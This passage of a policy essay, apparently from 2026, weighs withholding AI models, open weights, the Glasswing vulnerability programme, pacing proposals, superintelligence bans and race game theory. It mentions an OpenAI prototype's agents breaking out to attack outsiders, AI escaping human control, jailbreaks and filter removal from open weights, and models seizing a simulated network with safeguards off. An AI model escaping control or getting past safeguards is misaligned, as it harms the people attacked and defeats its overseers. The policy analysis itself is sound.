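But the episode also counts against Schneier's argument, because one company switched off its model worldwide at once. A developer that holds the only copies of a model can enforce a limit in every country. Schneier's objection about borders applies to laws, and his objection about private machines applies to open-weight models.

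| Limit | Whom it keeps out | Who gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer admits only chosen partners | Everyone else, in every country | Thieves, and rivals who build an equal model |
| Filters on a public closed model | Casual misusers and many defenders | People who trick the filter or use another model |
| Export order on a closed model | Foreign customers | Anyone for whom another model will do |
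| National ban on an open-weight model | Law-abiding companies in that country | People abroad, and people who kept a copy |

Each of these limits fails once an equally good model is available to all, and until then some of them work quite well.

### Resilience instead of a chokepoint

Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, object to the measures that lasting limits would require. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military force, even though uranium is hard to do without. To keep an AI capability from everyone, they argue, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and would probably end up licensing what companies may release. They ask supporters of such controls where they would stop, and whether they would also restrict AI researchers' movement between countries.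 Even then, one technical advance that made training cheaper could defeat the effort, and the damage would be greater if governments had prepared nothing else.

The kind of law they fear has a precedent. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version, which covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

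Their alternative is resilience, which doesn't depend on who has which model. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) illustrate it in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* with a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fake emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal designs and sell them to a foreign state. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping its staff's contact details private. It can make the attempt fail by training staff to spot such emails and letting very few of them open sensitive files. It can also limit the damage from a successful theft by planting false documents among the real ones.

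Kapoor and Narayanan point out that society has absorbed similar tools before. Programs called fuzzers, which look for security holes automatically, have outdone human experts for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. The internet's early years were rougher, and Kapoor and Narayanan recall that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. The comparison works well for finding holes but is less reassuring about agents that carry out a whole break-in, which no fuzzer could do.

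They admit that resilience is hard to achieve in practice because legislatures, agencies, hospitals and schools must act together, and the US government is bad at organising that. Limiting a model takes only a few companies or one official order. They also accept that restricting access for a short time can help defenders prepare, so they mainly disagree with people who want to hold a dangerous capability back indefinitely.

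### Keeping AI from terrorists

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to withhold advanced AI only from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments license the sale of advanced chips and track where each one is. A chip could estimate its location from the time signals take to reach it, and switch itself off if smuggled abroad. AI companies would guard their model weights well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees from stealing them, train models to refuse dangerous requests, and check who their customers are. They do not ask companies to keep out a superpower's spies, because they think that could take years and would drive away the many Chinese researchers American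 companies depend on.

Hendrycks and colleagues find theft by a rival superpower less alarming than publication, because anybody can use published weights. This makes their plan more modest than a ban on spread, but also fragile, because a single publication anywhere undoes everyone else's work. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the plan needs China's help. Hendrycks and colleagues think China would help out of self-interest, because nobody gains when terrorists get dangerous materials. They compare this to the American programme that helped to secure nuclear and chemical materials in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed.

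Schneier thinks global rules feel impossible, but by November 2026 China and its AI companies were setting limits that no treaty required. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model before release, Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba released its latest Qwen model without the weights. In October, China's commerce ministry had announced plans to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. The new models reportedly defend better and attack worse, which bears on Schneier's claim that nobody can build the defender's skills without the attacker's. However, users who have the weights may be able to train the missing skills back in.

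An analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson thinks Beijing increasingly sees hacking ability as a strategic asset. If so, China is keeping that ability for its own use, which would suit a plan to keep it from terrorists. But this would not reassure Amodei, whose chief fear is an authoritarian government with the strongest AI.

### A release that nobody can reverse

The case for more caution rests on irreversibility. AISI calls the risk from publishing a model that is very good at hacking "persistent and irreversible". A small calculation with invented numbers shows why irreversibility matters.

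Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model is dangerous in some way nobody has noticed. Publishing the weights is worth 10 units if the model is harmless and costs 100 if it isn't. Three more months of testing would settle the question, at a cost of 1 unit in delayed benefits. The expected results are:

Publish now: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

Test first: 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5

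Now suppose the developer could recall the model, so that a dangerous one would do only 5 units of damage before it disappeared. Publishing at once would be worth 9.25, and testing first would be a waste of time, even though the model and the odds are the same as before.

Rivals complicate this. Let *k* be the chance that someone else publishes an equally dangerous model during the three months. Testing then prevents the disaster only if nobody does, so it is worth the wait when

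0.05 × 100 × (1 − *k*) > 1

which means when *k* is below 80%. A developer well ahead of everyone else should therefore wait. One developer in a crowd gains little by waiting alone, which is roughly where OpenAI stood with gpt-oss. The crowd as a whole would still gain if all its members waited.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner agrees with Hendrycks and his co-authors that terrorists will try to use AI for attacks, that society isn't ready, and that a single attack could be catastrophic. She rejects only their remedy, nonproliferation, because the cost of any fixed capability keeps falling. She also criticises advocates of open models who show that a barrier won't hold but propose nothing to deal with the attacks.

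She proposes treating the time between a capability's first appearance in frontier models and its general availability as an *adaptation buffer*. During the buffer, everyone can see what criminals will soon be able to do. Governments could warn power grid operators about the coming threats and help them change their security practices. Software companies could use the best models to build new defences, and planners could prepare for recovery from a large attack. For biology she suggests stockpiling protective equipment, screening DNA orders, and developing vaccines that work against many strains. Many of these measures need no AI. She says she is no expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch.

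Limited, targeted restraint can lengthen the buffer by delaying the date when everybody has the capability, as when developers keep a new frontier model private and open equivalents follow months or years later. Better forecasting can also lengthen it, by letting preparation begin before the capability exists, and unlike restraint it does not deny anyone a model. Some companies already run trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner took this to mean that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

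How much an extra month is worth depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose they close a fixed share *r* of the remaining security holes each month. After *T* months the share still open is

(1 − *r*)^*T*

If defenders close 10% of the remaining holes each month, 53% are still open after six months and 39% after nine. Withholding the model for those three extra months would therefore leave attackers with over a quarter fewer holes to use. If defenders close only 1% a month, 94% are still open after six months and 91% after nine, so the extra time does almost nothing except delay both the attacks and the model's benefits.

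Toner suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation want only a delay of a year or two, and that their deeper worry is AI escaping human control. She thinks they talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. She believes this hurts their case, since listeners hear a demand for permanent and intrusive control.

### What defenders did with the Mythos months

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview in April 2026 tested the idea. The company gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 more, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic explained that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. A week later, after a wait of about nine weeks, the general public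 got Fable 5, which has filters on hacking. The full hacking ability has stayed with selected organisations for longer.

Some have disputed whether Anthropic had anything special to withhold. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, wrote that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds security holes better than other models. Later evidence suggests that finding holes is a widespread skill. In November the Israeli company A Security put seven models into the same harness and had them look for flaws it had planted in test web applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, at $0.81 per flaw, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $31.85 per flaw. Mythos was not among the seven, however, and an attacker also has to turn a hole into a working exploit.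 Mythos's ability to do that was worth withholding, since Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of them about building exploits, and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, states that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about six weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 security flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Some of the gain didn't require Mythos. Businesses using Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks.

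Open-source software fared much worse, because volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic used Mythos to scan more than a thousand open-source projects. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) follows Anthropic's public record of the scan through the autumn.

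| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws Anthropic said it had found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Flaws it had made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Flaws it had marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

In eight weeks Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 repairs to the record. The record understates what maintainers fixed, because they sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, and it leaves out the partners' own code. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed. Even so, the repairs are a small fraction of the findings.

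There are too few people to check and fix the flaws. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that by October Anthropic had checked only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidate flaws by hand, and had begun sending unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't security holes and six were minor. A volunteer spends an hour or an evening on each false alarm instead of on a real repair.

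In the formula, Mozilla has a high *r* and the volunteers have a very low one. Withholding a model for more months would do little for the volunteers, while paying them and checking reports better might help them a lot.

Garrity, by contrast, thinks Anthropic exaggerated the danger, because attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws. But few attackers had the model, and many of the flaws became public along with a fix. We would expect few of the flaws to be used if the danger was overstated, but also if withholding worked.

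#### Whether an open Mythos would have mattered

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, tried to settle this with a natural experiment. In early October he argued that if Mythos had leaked in April the world would have been "more or less fine". He reckoned that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level and that little had changed in the month or more since its release. Black October followed, and on 30 October he wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might not be the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how companies handle software.

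His premise looks doubtful. Barry's lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3, released in August, level with models from January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but short of the leading closed ones. So the calm in September is weak evidence about what would have happened if Mythos had been released openly in April. Weaker open models were also already causing some harm. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

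### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026 some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The industry responded on 24 July with a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 235 companies and organisations had signed it by 2 August, including Nvidia, Amazon and, as a later addition, OpenAI.

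The signatories concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They oppose a ban anyway. Attackers already use advanced AI, they argue, so defenders need models of similar ability. Outsiders can examine an open model for weaknesses, while a closed one can fail in ways that only its developer sees. Reliance on a few closed models would also create a few points at which everything could fail together. (The signatories defend distillation as well, as a normal technique that governments shouldn't confuse with theft.)

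Many of them would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computers that customers use to run open models, and hundreds of start-ups would rather adapt a free model than pay OpenAI or Anthropic for each request.

Anthropic, which sells only access to its own models, did not sign. In its reply, published on 27 July, Amodei denied ever having asked for a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good, and noted that banning American businesses from using them would not affect the people he worries about, such as terrorists, who are unlikely to run legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

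Unlike the signatories, he doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He fears that in biology wide access favours attackers. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with materials that are easy to get, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well.

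Amodei answered the charge of self-interest by saying that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal. His three proposals would also help Anthropic, since two would slow its Chinese rivals and the third would burden free models more than paid ones. A company whose closed model fails a test can add a filter and try again, but users can remove any filter from a model whose weights are published. This gives closed models a commercial advantage, but it is also a real difference in risk, so his interest doesn't make the proposal wrong. Both sides accept that nobody can recall a published model. They disagree about which models are dangerous enough for that to matter, and tests are a sensible way to find out.

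The useful way to test an open model is to test the worst version that other people could make from it, with its refusals trained away. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the US government's voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude open models, partly because of a campaign led by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. He wants the reviews to cover open models, with a ban on any model that fails.

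Critics reply that a ban would stop only the law-abiding. MacCarthy answers that people say the same about guns, yet gun bans have made many countries safer. He adds that most people get open-weight models from sites such as Hugging Face and run them on rented computers, and American law can reach those companies. This argument is persuasive for casual misuse and for the largest models, which need data-centre hardware. It is weaker for foreign governments and well-funded gangs, and MacCarthy himself concludes that closing this gap requires help from other countries, above all China. A ban is also much easier to enforce before a model is published than afterwards, when copies are already abroad.

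### Whether a delay is worth having

Withholding a model can be worthwhile even if it only delays the model's spread. A fire door holds for perhaps half an hour, which is useful as long as people can leave the building in that time. To show that a delay isn't worth having, someone would have to show that defenders can't use the time, or that the restriction hinders them more than it hinders attackers.

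Both are sometimes true. Volunteer maintainers could use little of the extra time that restricting Mythos gave them. Refusing to help Hugging Face with analysis that GLM-5.2 would do for free protected nobody. A reasonable rule would restrict a capability only until a freely available model can match it. Anthropic has moved some way towards this. The first criterion in its draft scheme for grading jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards, is how far the trick takes a user beyond tools that anyone can get. Developers also need to vet defenders before an emergency. Anthropic set up a programme in the spring that lifts some filters for verified security professionals, but a company that has never applied will find out in the middle of an attack that it needed to.

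Biology is different because defences may take years to develop. A few months of withholding would then allow little preparation, which strengthens the case for not publishing a dangerous model at all. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack depends on materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and that governments can act on all of these now, for example by screening DNA orders. Governments can take these measures even if dangerous models are withheld, and a single failure could be so bad that it would be odd to choose only one approach.

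Toner puts two limits on her argument, one of which is that AI may advance too fast. Society could then face several new threats within a few years, along with economic upheaval and international crises, and she doesn't "particularly like our chances". The autumn of 2026 came uncomfortably close to her description. On 1 December AISI revealed that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of the most sensitive part of a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical cost for GPT-6.2 Astra as $168 and the time as about 15 hours. The test was easier than a real break-in because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position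 than planned. Still, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told all organisations to reassess their risks. When the next buffer began, defenders had not yet repaired most of the flaws Mythos found in the spring.

Her other limit concerns AI that escapes human control. She writes that people have long experience of adapting as dangerous tools reach criminals, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Withholding has a more basic weakness against this risk, because the developer still has the model. None of the limits that Schneier and his opponents argue about would have prevented the July break-in, since OpenAI was already withholding the prototype when it got out.

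## Slowing models that have not been built

Slowing might have prevented the July break-in if OpenAI had put off building its prototype until it knew how to keep its agents from attacking outsiders. Even supporters of restraint sometimes blur the difference between slowing development and withholding its results. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. That would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI's prototype was already unreleased in July.

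### A new bottle for each generation

The strongest evidence for the "genie" argument concerns copies of released models, but nobody can copy, leak or steal the weights of a model that has not been trained. Whoever is about to train a new generation of AI can therefore still decide not to, however many earlier models have spread.

What has already spread limits this reply, because it makes new models easier to build. Engineers know the methods, and AI now does much of the work. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its own systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's plan.

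The other limit is that rivals can keep going when the leaders stop. If the leaders paused today and their nearest rivals were seven months behind, the rivals would need at least seven months to catch up, and probably longer, because they would have no newer models to learn from. They would then have to decide whether to go further. A pause by the leaders alone gains time but can't hold for decades.

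So the spread of existing models is no reason to think slowing the development of new ones is pointless. Someone who holds 6a about future models has to argue that rivals will build them anyway.

### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei explains why he now supports a slowdown after rejecting the idea in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause. He asked then what anyone would do with the extra time. Models couldn't yet deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what goes wrong. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would still train new models but take enough time to make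 them safe and let outsiders confirm it.

The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each leading company gives outside experts, such as the testing organisation METR, the same kind of access as employees. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, in training as well as on finished models, and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
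2. *Coordination among democracies.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, so this step needs government help. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion column, describes the request as an antitrust waiver.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. The column lists four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modelled on SALT, the American–Soviet agreements that capped numbers of missiles.

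His conditions on China limit the second step. In a passage that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects "will pull ahead". He therefore wants the largest possible lead. He asks Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and to act against smuggling, model theft, unauthorised distillation and Chinese use of data centres abroad.

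The November sequel turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it was unsafe. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. They would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

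Anthropic has adopted weaker versions of some of these itself. It delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused new frontier releases until it gets better at spotting misuse. It also bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except for safety research.

#### What a waiting period would do

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. In an idealised example of AI development running away, a company needs 60 days to build a model, and each new model halves the time needed for the next. The building times of 60, 30, 15 days and so on never add up to more than 120 days, so in theory the company could build any number of generations in four months.

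| Wait before a new model may help build the next | Models finished in the first year |
|---|---|
| None | No limit on paper |
| 14 days | 18 |
| 60 days | 5 |
| 90 days | 3 |

Real development wouldn't speed up so neatly, because experiments need chips as well as ideas. The company could also keep building with its older models during the wait, so the rule would constrain it less than the table shows.

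The rule also limits how often models improve but not how much they improve each time. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, quoted in Common Dreams, thinks the waiting periods are too short and that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating".

### Whether Amodei has changed his mind

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that people could steer AI's development but not stop it. That August, Fortune (2025) reported that he got angry when people called him a doomer who "wants to slow things down". In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", and that AI was such a "glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very hard to impose any restraint on it (quoted in Observer, *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks*, 2026). Eight months later he asked the whole industry for restraint.

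His views are more consistent than those quotations suggest. He has always said that nobody can stop AI, but he never said that its speed was fixed. Even in 2025 he wanted the United States to build up a lead over China so that it could use part of that lead for safety, and the new plan also depends on such a lead. He changed his mind about how valuable extra time is and how urgently companies need it. He can't easily defend his indignation in August 2025, though, because he now does want to slow AI down.

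The harder problem is Amodei's reason for going no further, which is that a pause would be "infeasible and undesirable". If Congress can hold every American company to a slower pace, it can also make them all stop, so a pause is infeasible only because of other countries. The blogger thezvi wants Amodei to say whether a universal, indefinite pause would be desirable. If Amodei said yes, he would differ from people who want a ban only in arguing that others will not stop. If he said no, he would be relying on AI's benefits and on his belief that companies can build it safely, a belief thezvi complains he never explains.

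### Banning superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want an international treaty that bans building superintelligence, and the campaigner Andrea Miotti also wants a ban. Max Tegmark calls the competition to build it a "suicide race" because a system that nobody can control would be as dangerous to the winner as to the loser.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helped found, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polls in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe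 and controllable.

The case for a ban rests on the premise that nobody knows a safer design for a system far beyond human ability. If that is true, the advice to choose the least dangerous design may help with today's models but not with such a system. Developers also couldn't rely on correcting their methods after a failure, because they might not get another chance after the first serious one.

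The premise is well supported as a description of what people know now, since nobody has a safety proof even for today's frontier models. But a safe design may still exist, so the premise supports a ban that lasts until somebody finds one, as the 2025 statement proposes, better than it supports a permanent ban.

Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI was impossible, but this doesn't satisfy people who want a ban. They think companies should have to show that safe AI is possible before continuing, and that a company racing its competitors is badly placed to notice that it ought to stop. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, whom Common Dreams also quotes, add that scientists can't reliably judge how dangerous a model may become, so approving models one at a time would let companies continue dangerously with "a stamp of approval".

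A ban must also define what it forbids. Roussel and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields, but a developer may not know that a system meets this definition until after training it. The term has also become less useful. In September, President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports.

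### Objections that do not depend on spread

Opponents of slowing often give several reasons at once, but only the claim that others will not stop belongs to the "genie" argument. Even if a single company owned all AI, someone could believe that the danger is exaggerated or that slowing leads to deaths.

#### The danger is exaggerated

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. He calls the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), published two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. He also fears that policy based on "science fiction" would slow the adoption of AI and weaken America's competitive position. Nvidia earns more when everyone builds AI faster, though its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that have warned Washington most loudly.

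Nathan Lambert made a more careful version of this objection on a ChinaTalk podcast. He thought it was a small step from the July attack to agents that hack into somebody's bank, but a "very, very big jump" from there to extinction. That is a good reason not to treat the attack as evidence that AI will cause extinction. It is a much weaker objection to Amodei's plan, because Amodei's immediate fear is a botnet.

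#### Slowing costs lives

Amodei takes this objection seriously because his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so by his estimate each year of delay could lead to a great many deaths.

By a rough estimate, if a year's delay lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives in expectation. About 60 million people die each year, so that is more than AI could save in that year even if it prevented every death. If the delay lowered the chance by only 0.1 points, it would save eight million, fewer than cancer kills in a year. A slowdown that does little for safety could lead to more deaths than it prevents. What developers do with the time therefore matters a great deal.

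Rules can also target only the dangerous work. Fist, Khan and colleagues propose in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that if AI's role in its own development crosses a danger threshold, the government should give companies reasons to move resources from the riskiest research to safety and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the drawbacks, so they recommend measures that would be worth having either way.

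#### Companies should not set their own pace

Other critics object to the people in charge. Dave Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it. Evaluators invited by a company have no such backing, and if the company pays its own staff several times as much, the evaluators will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Early experience gives him some support. Thezvi reports that companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them access to everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets.

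Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, says the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted by the end of November was an industry draft. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Amodei now says states should be free to go further than Congress, and Bullock says he would be delighted if Anthropic backed a bill that matched the essay.

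These are arguments for public rules and publicly employed inspectors, so they support slowing by law. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, draws the opposite conclusion. According to Freedom Bunker, he warns that officials who could switch AI off could be as dangerous as the companies, and that the leading firms would write the rules to keep newcomers out. The risk is real, but lawmakers can reduce it by applying the rules only to the few most capable models.

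### "If we stop, they will not"

*US-China AI rivalry puts global AI governance at a crossroads* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump refused Amodei's request because, he said, the United States must keep its lead over China and "whoever wins AI wins". He has also called fear of AI a "hoax". The two remarks are in tension, because a technology powerful enough to decide the contest between nations would be dangerous if used carelessly.

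His main argument is that China will keep going, so America should too. That advice may be wrong even if the forecast about China is right.

To see when it is right, imagine two equally matched countries that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If only one races, it wins, but there is a 15% chance that its AI escapes control, the figure that Roussel and colleagues use. If both race, they cut more corners, and suppose the chance rises to 25%. Losing control costs each country *C*. If both pause, they develop the technology safely later, with an even chance of winning. Each country can then expect:

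| What the two countries do | Formula | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| We race, they pause | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| We pause, they race | −0.15*C* | −0.15 | −0.45 | −0.75 |
| Both race | 0.375 − 0.25*C* | 0.13 | −0.38 | −0.88 |

When losing control is only as bad as winning is good (*C* = 1), each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. "They will not stop, so we should not" is then sound advice, although both countries would be better off if both paused.

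At *C* = 3, each side's best choice is to copy its rival. The advice to race is therefore sound only if the forecast that the rival will race is correct. If each side believes that forecast, both will race and it will come true.

At *C* = 5, pausing is better even against a rival that races, because joining the race adds more danger than the chance of winning is worth. The advice is then wrong even if the forecast is right. The example differs here from Grace's game, in which a second builder added no danger.

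The exact boundaries are *C* = 2.3 and *C* = 3.75. They depend on the invented figure of 25%. If a second racer added no danger, the last case would not arise.

The boundaries also depend on how bad it is to lose. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, they would fall to about 1.3 and 2.3, leaving more room for a pause. A leader who insists that whoever wins AI wins everything therefore makes a pause harder to agree on.

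Roussel and colleagues reach similar results with a fuller model, and add a case in which the countries are unequal. A leader that is confident of winning and afraid of disaster pauses, while the country behind sees a chance to overtake and sprints. The New Indian Express's columnist thinks Amodei's plan assumes this case and tries to prevent the overtaking with chip controls. In the columnist's reading, the solution is for the follower to become more afraid of disaster, but Amodei gives chips three paragraphs and sharing incident data with Beijing only one sentence. But the gap between the countries in the model includes computing power, so chip controls are relevant to this case too.

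Belief in one's own carefulness also makes the race worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this the "Saviour's Trap". In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the gain from building first instead of second is

π_self × *V* − *I* + *D* × (π_self − π_rival)

where *V* is the prize, *I* the investment, *D* the damage from a disaster, and each π is the chance that the developer's AI turns out safe, as the player sees it. If a disaster is ten times as bad as the prize is good, and a country thinks its own AI 95% likely to be safe and its rival's 85%, the last term alone is worth as much as the whole prize. Both sides can believe this at once. Amodei's statement that authoritarian states must not build AI first may be right, but Chinese officials who trusted their own system more would have the same reason to hurry.

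*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) disputes that winning a race to superintelligence would be so valuable. Superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when people would be most likely to lose control of it. Rival powers that expected this advantage would also have reason to attack first. So the more decisive a government thinks winning would be, the more dangerous it should expect the race to be.

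### What each side could check

At *C* = 3, a country should pause if it thinks the rival is at least 43% likely to pause too, so inspections that raise its confidence from 30% to 60% would change its decision. At *C* = 1, each country would like to cheat on an agreement. Keeping the agreement yields 0.50, while cheating yields 0.70 if nobody notices and 0.13 if the rival notices at once and starts racing too. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of immediate detection exceeds about 35%, so the checks can be imperfect but have to work quickly.

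A slowdown in AI development would be hard to verify. According to a New Indian Express column, the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because nobody could detect them reliably from a distance, and SALT worked because satellites could count missiles. Nobody can measure the rate at which an AI improves itself in a comparable way, and from outside, a data centre training a model's successor looks just like one answering users' questions.

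Governments could track chips and large data centres more easily than algorithms, and a treaty banning superintelligence would probably have to begin by locating the world's AI chips and monitoring them. But better algorithms can make a model more capable without more computing, so a cap on computing would limit only part of the danger. Inspectors inside the companies could see things that satellites can't, so embedded evaluators would be the most useful part of Amodei's plan for an international agreement, if China and the United States ever admitted each other's evaluators.

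### Whether China would stop

China has not offered to slow down. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof" that the United States is seeking technological hegemony. The state-run Global Times quoted the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who said Amodei accepts that pacing AI development will need China's cooperation but openly seeks to widen America's lead over it.

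That complaint is reasonable, because a country has little reason to join a slowdown that would keep it behind. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of how China would answer an offer of equal limits. The two governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in November.

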